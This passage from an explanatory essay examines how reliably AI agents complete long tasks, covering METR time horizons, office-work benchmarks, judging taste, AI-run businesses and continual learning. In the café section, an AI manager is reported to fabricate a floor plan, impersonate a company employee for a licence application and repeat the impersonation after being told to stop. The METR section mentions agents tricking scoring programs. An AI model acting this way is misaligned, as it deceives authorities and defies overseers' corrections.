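2. The model writes an instruction to use one of the tools, for example to run the shop's tests.
3. The harness carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text.
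4. The model receives the longer text and writes its next instruction.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model writes that it has finished or the run reaches a time or token limit. The weights don't change during the run, so anything the agent finds out exists only in the text and in the files it has changed. If a test fails, the error message is added to the text, and the model can try a different repair. Faulty code that no test covers produces no such message, so the model may write more code that depends on the mistake.

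### Compounding errors and recovery

LeCun's objection to long reasoning applies to agents too. If one wrong step ruins the task, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it can repair nine in ten of its errors, that chance rises to 90%.

However, trying to recover from errors can do harm, because a model asked to reconsider its answers may spoil correct ones (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). Suppose the agent reviews every step, fixing 90% of errors but spoiling 1% of correct steps. About 1.1% of steps then end up wrong, and the chance of completing all 100 falls to 33%, which is worse than with no review. Feedback from outside the model, such as a failed test, is valuable because it rarely flags a correct step as wrong.

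All these figures hold only if an error at one step has no effect on the next. In experiments that *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites, models that answered immediately were more likely to make errors after earlier ones. When one of the models, Qwen3, reasoned before each answer, its accuracy at the hundredth turn held up fairly well.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that two reasoning models got the first steps of a task right less often when the whole task had twice as many steps. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to read. A long task can therefore be harder than a short one from the first step, before errors accumulate.

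### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can say exactly how many steps it takes to repair a program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version:

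1. **Collect tasks.** Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The original 170 took people between one second and 16 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. **Time people on them.** METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
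3. **Run the agent.** It attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. **Read off the 50% point.** The time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success in half of all attempts.

The curve has the form

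P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β equal to 1, the curve gives 80% for a 15-minute task, 50% for an hour and 20% for four hours.

The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long agents work on them. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

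### From one hour to 27

| METR's estimate | Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | |

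In 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, which is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so progress seems to have sped up during this period. METR changed its tasks in that time, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set.

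The confidence intervals are so wide partly because there were few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that for many of the long tasks, the time a human would need was a guess. Cotra works at METR but does not take its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the times people took on the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

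### A constant rate of failure

A 50% horizon gives no direct information about how long a task can be if the agent must almost always succeed. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon as its half-life:

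P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks. The horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.322 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%.

| Required success rate | Longest task for an agent with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
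| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 2 minutes |

Ord compared exponential curves with METR's results for six agents. The exponential curves fit about as well as METR's own and have one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he did not run a formal test.

Ord's formula can be checked against the 80% horizons that METR publishes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR first reported 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, where the formula predicts 19. In March 2026, METR (2026) said it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its figures for the same model that month were about 55 and 20 minutes, and the formula predicts 18 at 80%. The formula was less accurate for GPT-5, predicting 44 minutes at 80%, while tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figure as 25.

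The model is accurate to within a factor of two at an 80% success rate. Nobody has tested it at 99%, where the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's type of curve, with β equal to 1, would give an agent with a 27-hour horizon a 99% horizon of 16 minutes instead of 23. METR does not publish 99% horizons. One of its researchers estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty (METR, 2026).

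Ord has since changed his mind. In a 2026 analysis that Zhao quotes, he concludes that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. Suppose an agent has a constant 50% chance of success per hour of work on half of all tasks, which are hard, and a constant 99% chance on the other half, which are easy. It completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks and about 45% of ten-hour tasks, almost all of them easy. If every task had the same 74.5% hourly chance of success, it would complete only about 5% of ten-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

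Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these two effects. An anonymous study that Zhao cites used them and found that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's new conclusion. But its method assumes that difficulty does not change with length, and Zhao's experiments give a reason to doubt that. For now, a constant failure rate is only a useful rule of thumb.

### Objections to the time horizon

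METR's chart is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects several of the conclusions people draw from the chart.

Most of the tasks involve software, one of the things language models do best. METR responded in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by applying the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. They were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. These results support the claim that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but they also mean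 that the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks like METR's.

METR also times people who are new to the code. A programmer who has maintained a system for years might fix in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for such experts, and says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It argues that the comparison is fair because the agent is new to the code too. This is reasonable for comparing abilities, but an employer compares the agent with the person who already works there.

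Another objection is that agents fail at some tasks however often they try. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In an analysis that Zhao cites, all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs. An agent with a 50% success rate therefore doesn't have an even chance on every task. Trying again often won't help, but an employer who can tell in advance which tasks an agent will complete can rely on it for those.

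The shortage of long tasks became serious as models improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May there were again too few long tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It used the harder tasks in November to address this problem.

Even with enough tasks, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore move from a two-minute to a 30-minute horizon, nearly four doublings, with only a small improvement in ability.

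Finally, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, no colleagues are involved, and a program can check the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence from real research tasks that the company's staff give to agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference (running a trained model).

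*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with projections of METR's chart. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's central estimate of the horizon at OpenAI is about 12 minutes. The ratios depend partly on the projections, which Naam bases on models' scores on other tests. They may also be higher because people give agents some tasks that nobody could complete.

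Even so, 12 minutes is very short. If OpenAI's agents failed at a constant rate, their 46% success on tasks of about three hours would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. This suggests that failures on real work depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

### Everyday computer work

Two benchmarks test work that an office employee might do. OSWorld 2.0 asks an agent to complete 108 tasks using websites and professional desktop programs. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and an agent fully succeeds at a task only if it passes all of them.

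In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the table in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, completing 44.33% of the tasks in full. Its partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed, was 77.67%. If an agent had an independent 78% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete a task with 27 checkpoints only about once in a thousand attempts. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, as they are in METR's data. On the tasks it did not complete, Opus 5 still passed about 60% of the checkpoints on average. An employer would count many of those tasks as failures, such as an expense claim with the wrong amount in one field.

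*OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that earlier agents failed because they lost track of the user's conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. They seldom failed because they couldn't operate the programs, so most of their failures were failures of autonomy in the sense used here.

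*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work that spans several business applications. It bases its tasks on how customers use Zapier, a service that connects such applications, and covers sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. An agent might, for example, have to record a new order in the customer database, notify the right colleague and book a delivery, while following a policy document that forbids deliveries to customers with unpaid bills. The agent has to find out for itself which requests each application accepts.

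Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that a program checks the final state of every application. The program also checks that the agent changed nothing else, so an agent cannot pass by changing every record that might be relevant. Agents can take up to 50 steps but rarely need them all.

The best score on AutomationBench in April 2026 was 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 17.4%, according to LLM Stats' *AutomationBench*. Trouble reading a screen cannot explain the low scores, because these agents sent requests directly to the applications. Length alone cannot explain them either, since the tasks take fewer than 50 steps. An agent that completed 17.4% of 50-step tasks would be getting 96.6% of its steps right, if all steps were equally hard and one error were enough to fail. Much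 of the difficulty probably comes from having to satisfy many conditions at once, with no signal when one is missed.

### Replacing a worker

An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours. An agent attempts it first, and the employee spends an hour checking the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. The employee then spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours on each task, which saves three. If checking takes four hours, it saves nothing. This is one reason agents have been so useful for programming and formal proofs, where automatic checks are quick.

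In this example, however, the employer still needs someone who can do the job. To replace that person, the agent must be reliable enough to work unchecked. An agent that succeeds at 80% of day-long tasks has a 33% chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure. At 99%, the chance is 95%, and the agent would fail about twice in a working year.

Under Ord's model, 99% success on eight-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, or 14 working weeks. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in about 16 months. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that the model holds at 99%, and it would apply only to tasks like METR's. METR's researcher also warns that some work is worth automating only above 98% success, and that a longer horizon does not proportionally reduce the need for people. An agent that needs help half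 as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

People are not perfectly reliable either. The professionals in METR's data succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half, though they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Ord noticed that as tasks got longer, people's success rate fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Employees can also limit the damage by saying when they are stuck, whereas the agents in OSWorld 2.0 tended to guess.

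Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

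## Decisions with no agreed score

A café owner makes open-ended decisions, which have no fixed list of options and no agreed score. The owner has to decide whether a task is worth doing, while an employee who gets the task from a manager doesn't.

A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves. A café owner could change the menu, hire a second barista, move to another street or do something no café has tried, and much of the skill is in thinking of the options. The owner also has to decide what the café is for. The café that makes the most money may not be the one where the neighbours like to meet, and no rule determines how much profit to give up for a better meeting place.

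Even when the goal is settled, the results of a decision come late and depend partly on chance, whereas AlphaGo Zero got a clear result at the end of every game. Suppose a café's daily sales typically differ from their average by about $50, and a new sandwich would add $10 a day. With 200 days of sales before the change and 200 after it, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is 50 × √(2/200), or $5. The extra $10 stands out clearly from chance only after all 400 days, and by then prices and customers have changed too.

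### Picking the best of 100 attempts

When no program can supply a verifiable reward, a person or another system has to judge the model's attempts. A simple calculation shows how much the judge's mistakes matter.

Suppose a model writes 100 business plans whose quality follows a bell curve. A perfect judge picks the best plan, which is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. A real judge's score is the plan's quality plus a random error. If r is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of quality, then

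average gain = 2.51 / √(1 + r²)

The errors spread the scores out by a factor of √(1 + r²), so the winning plan's score is 2.51 × √(1 + r²) above the average. But only a fraction 1/(1 + r²) of that lead comes from quality, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives the formula.

| Judge's error compared with the spread in quality | Gain from picking the best of 100, in standard deviations | Attempts a perfect judge would need for about the same gain |
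|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 100 |
| Equally large | 1.8 | 16 |
| Three times as large | 0.8 | 3 |

Making more attempts helps little. When errors are three times as large as the spread in quality, going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the gain only from 0.8 to 1.2. Averaging the scores of nine independent judges helps more, because it cuts the error to a third and raises the gain from 0.8 to 1.8 with the original 100 plans.

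Averaging reduces only random errors. If all nine judges overrate long plans, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias. Training then makes the problem worse, because the model learns to write longer plans whether or not they are better.

### Ratings, model judges and written criteria

Experts are the obvious judges of decisions with no agreed score, but they often disagree. Anthropic found this when it built TASTE, a test of judgment about AI safety research proposals. A model wrote the proposals and experienced researchers rated them. At first, the ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting the raters discuss their scores, and keeping only the scores they felt confident about, raised agreement to 68%.

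Under the bell-curve assumptions above, two equally noisy raters who agree 53% of the time have errors about three times as large as the spread in quality. At 68% agreement, their errors are about as large as the spread. The rise in agreement therefore roughly matches the difference between the last two rows of the table, although some of it came from leaving out the hard cases.

The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is weak evidence that the model has any judgment of this kind.

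Human ratings are also slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for visual design, points to known biases in such judges. The order and length of two answers can affect which one the judge prefers, and the judge may favour its own writing.

Even a test with human answers can reward the wrong thing. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a pilot test in which three experts chose the better of two designs in 250 pairs. The preferred design nearly always came first, so always picking the first one would have scored 95.6%. Following a clue in the file names would have scored 91.2%. After the researchers shuffled the order, all five models they tested got every question about craft right, so those pairs were too easy to show any difference in taste.

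Written criteria make a judgment easier to check. *DesignTaste*, for example, has its judge score each design on five stated qualities, so a reader can see what a high score means. But the criteria cover only what their writers thought of. A plan for a café might meet every criterion by including a budget, a list of suppliers and a response to bad reviews, and still put the café on a street with no foot traffic. A model trained on those criteria would learn to include the required items without learning to choose a good location.

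### A vending machine, a shop and a café

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin compares several attempts to test AI on work that is closer to running a business. The easiest is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People graded the original answers and AI graded the later ones, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human answers, so the models must have improved a lot.

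Each GDPval task comes with a description of what to produce. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, leaves more decisions to the model. The model receives $500 and a vending machine and must make as much money as it can by choosing products, dealing with suppliers and setting prices. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make over $60,000.

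The best strategy in the simulation is to bargain suppliers down until the stock is almost free, and then sell only products with a high profit margin, such as family-sized bags of crisps. According to Wiblin, the models don't work out what the simulation rewards, as a sensible person would. But some recent models also did worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, and the simulation rewards cutthroat tactics. A low score can therefore reflect a better decision about which goals to pursue.

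The AI Village puts models to work on real projects, alone or in groups. Over one to two years, the models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment. They gained 98 newsletter subscribers, and 23 people came to an event they organised in a San Francisco park. Earlier models often lost track of their tasks, and people had to step in. Later models kept track better but spent too much time planning instead of acting.

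Andon Labs has also put AI managers in charge of two real businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | Mona | Luna, based on Claude |
| Time open by July 2026 | About two months | About three months |
| Money at the start | $18,000 | $94,000 |
| Money in July 2026 | $2,000 | $64,000 |

Mona hired two baristas, managed them through a messaging service, found electricity and broadband suppliers, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It usually ordered coffee and food on time, but sometimes missed the deadline, which left the café with nothing to sell. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. When tomatoes kept going bad, it switched to canned tomatoes for the sandwiches.

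Other mistakes were more serious. Mona made up a floor plan for the outdoor seating application. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

The café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries by July. If nobody added money, it must have spent about $26,000, some of it probably on the one-off cost of opening. At that rate, the remaining $2,000 would last about a week. Luna's shop lost about $10,000 a month, mostly to rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well, but it bought too many toilet seats for the bathroom and tried to sell the extras to customers. It did almost no long-term strategic planning.

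The losses are weaker evidence than the individual decisions. Many new cafés fail under human owners too, and without a similar café run by a human, nobody can tell how much of the loss Mona caused. But ordering eggs that nobody can cook is a mistake in any café. Still, both businesses opened and served customers, which takes hundreds of ordinary decisions that no program checks.

AA-Briefcase tests models on about a month of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. They have to sort through thousands of messy files and balance the demands of different people. Fable, the best-performing model, met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

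### Judgment in research

Researchers also have to make open-ended decisions when they choose a problem, decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two skills on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

They used two agents to separate judgment from programming ability. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which is the same model in every run, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

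Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's efficiency was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up, so the recent change is mainly that models reach a good result faster.

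In the transcripts, the models still had trouble with noisy feedback. Training the same network twice from different random numbers gives slightly different scores. The best human experts measured this variation first, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so it could mistake a chance gain for a real one.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either, and nor did the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the better models did. The result therefore gives no reason to think that people are inventive in a way that the models are not, but neither group showed such inventiveness on these tasks.

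TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model predicts what researchers will do, which is not quite the same as good judgment, because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss.

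Wiblin recounts that Anthropic compared Claude's judgment with that of its own researchers. Claude Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time when the researcher thought, looking back, that they had gone in the wrong one, but only 20% of the time when the researcher thought the decision had been strong. AI judges with access to the research's outcome decided which direction was better. The 64% comes from cases selected because a person had made a mistake, so it cannot show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general.

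In November 2026, METR added hard-to-score tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is METR's own speciality, so its standard was probably high. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, though they do better on programming.

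### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. AGI Society notes that Marcus referred back to the list of tasks when Huang declared that AGI had arrived.

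The bet is still open, so the right-hand column below is an assessment of the evidence and not a ruling.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Unsettled. GPT-5 was still weak at visual processing in 2025 |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including what the text only implies | Plausible, but "reliably" is a high standard |
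| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Unsettled. Models write fluently, but Mona's floor plan is a recent example of invention |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Mostly achieved for games without time pressure, such as those in ARC-AGI-3. Fast games are harder |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Unsettled. A program can check that a case exists, but not whether the argument persuades |
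| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Partly achieved. Agents build whole applications from a short prompt, but "bug-free" is hard to establish |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not established. Success depends on critics' taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not established, for the same reason |
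| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed. The proofs of 2026 are the best candidates, but people contributed to some of them and the credit for others is contested |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close to achieved. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, though "arbitrary" covers much more than one proof |

The evidence is strongest for the games and formal proofs, where a program can score the results, and weakest for the books and screenplays, which are judged almost entirely on taste. For Brundage to win, AI would have to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, because the other seven tasks are not enough.

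### Does judgment carry over from checkable work?

Much of the disagreement about AI's future concerns whether skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over to decisions that no program can check.

One reason to expect them to is that checkable problems also require judgment along the way. Lean can check a finished proof, but it doesn't list the possible approaches or identify the promising ones. According to Wiblin, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, it listed possible approaches and worked through them, giving up on one after another until a single approach remained, which it kept working on. A reward for the final answer can teach a model to make such choices well.

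TasteVal offers some support. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that research judgment may be improving as a by-product of general progress, without companies training for it directly. To test what happens when a model can't see its score, they told the Researcher on four of the tasks that its work would be scored, but not how.

| Model | Efficiency with the score visible | Efficiency with the score hidden |
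|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' efficiency, but Opus 5.0's advantage over the older Opus 4.5 carried over completely. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient when the score was visible and about nine times when it was hidden. This may be partly because Opus 5.0 was better at making its own test. It often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

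With only two models and four tasks, the margins of error are wide. The hidden score was also a fixed number that a good researcher could guess at, and no such number exists for deciding whether a café should be profitable or pleasant.

Other evidence suggests that much of the progress stays close to work that companies can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. At OpenAI, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's data. If skill carried over fully from tests to real work, the gap between the two should not have widened like this, unless people were also giving the agents harder kinds of work.

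In a comment on *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, one of TASTE's creators says that training a model to do well on one hard-to-verify test may not help it on others. The commenter thinks models would already be much stronger if such skills transferred easily.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. This division may reflect caution as much as the system's lack of ability, since a company has good reasons to have people make such decisions.

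The evidence supports some transfer, at least to research tasks with a definite aim, but there is much less evidence of transfer to choosing the aim. Wiblin notes that people also disagree about speed, because they have no common scale for comparing progress on messy work with progress on clean work. He would see it as a big sign of approaching AGI if Andon Labs' businesses began to make a profit in competition with human managers. A single shop might be profitable only because of its location, so a fair test would randomly assign AI and human managers to many shops.

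## Learning after training ends

By July 2026, Luna had run Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco for about three months. A human manager would have learned, for example, which suppliers deliver late and what the regular customers like. But unless Andon Labs had switched to a newer model, Luna's weights were the same as on opening day. Anything it had found out existed only in records such as messages and notes.

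Developers freeze the weights of nearly all deep learning systems when training ends, so a user who corrects a mistake on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday. A model capable of continual learning would keep learning after its release without losing its earlier knowledge.

The obvious way for a network to keep learning after training ends is to keep running gradient descent on each day's experience. But new training can overwrite old knowledge, and a network that trains for long enough can lose much of its ability to learn.

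### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny network has to predict whether a bird can fly. It has one input for feathers and one for a light body, and each is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The output is the weighted sum of the inputs, and it should be 1 if the bird can fly and 0 if it can't. Both weights start at 0.

The network first trains on sparrows. A sparrow has feathers and a light body, so both inputs are 1, and gradient descent raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5 and the output is 1. Then the network trains only on penguins, which have feathers but a heavy body. Its output for a penguin is 0.5 but should be 0. The input for a light body is 0, so only the feathers weight can change, and it falls to 0. The network now gives the correct output for penguins, but its output for a sparrow has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

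The network could get both birds right with a weight of 0 for feathers and 1 for a light body, and it would reach those weights if sparrows and penguins alternated. It forgets sparrows because gradient descent on the penguin examples reduces only the error on penguins, even if that changes the answer for sparrows. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

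Mixing old examples with new ones prevents forgetting, but it is expensive. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on all the data, old and new. This can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

### Loss of plasticity

Dohare and colleagues studied the other problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. They call this loss of plasticity.

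In the first experiment, networks learned to tell apart one pair of object types after another, drawn from the 1,000 types in ImageNet. A network might learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. On early pairs, networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th pair, their scores were close to or below those of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

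In the second experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old pictures, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds, its earlier training made it less accurate than the new network, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

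The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, a standard method did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed at every attempt.

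Part of the explanation is that units become dormant. If a unit replaces negative totals with 0, and training makes its total negative for every input, it always outputs 0. The slope of the error with respect to its weights is then 0, so gradient descent stops changing them and the unit stays dormant. In the robot's network, most units became dormant. Others came to respond too similarly, so the network lost the variety its random starting weights had provided.

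The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training:

1. **Measure each unit's usefulness.** The program multiplies the size of a unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.
2. **Replace the least useful unit.** The new unit gets random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights start at 0, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does.
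3. **Protect the new unit for a while.** Its usefulness also starts at 0, so without protection the program would soon replace it again.

The method rarely replaces units. In the second experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, yet this completely removed the loss of plasticity. It also did best on the ImageNet pairs, where a simple penalty on large weights worked well too. Several popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse.

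Dohare and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning does not work when learning has to continue. But a small change fixed the problem, so it can't be a basic limit of neural networks. The networks they tested were also small, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, and networks may not lose the ability to learn at all over a small number of tasks.

### Why on-the-job learning might be decisive

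The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that language models could not replace most office workers without continual learning. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from these models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves, including what his audience likes, but he had no way to make a model improve like that.

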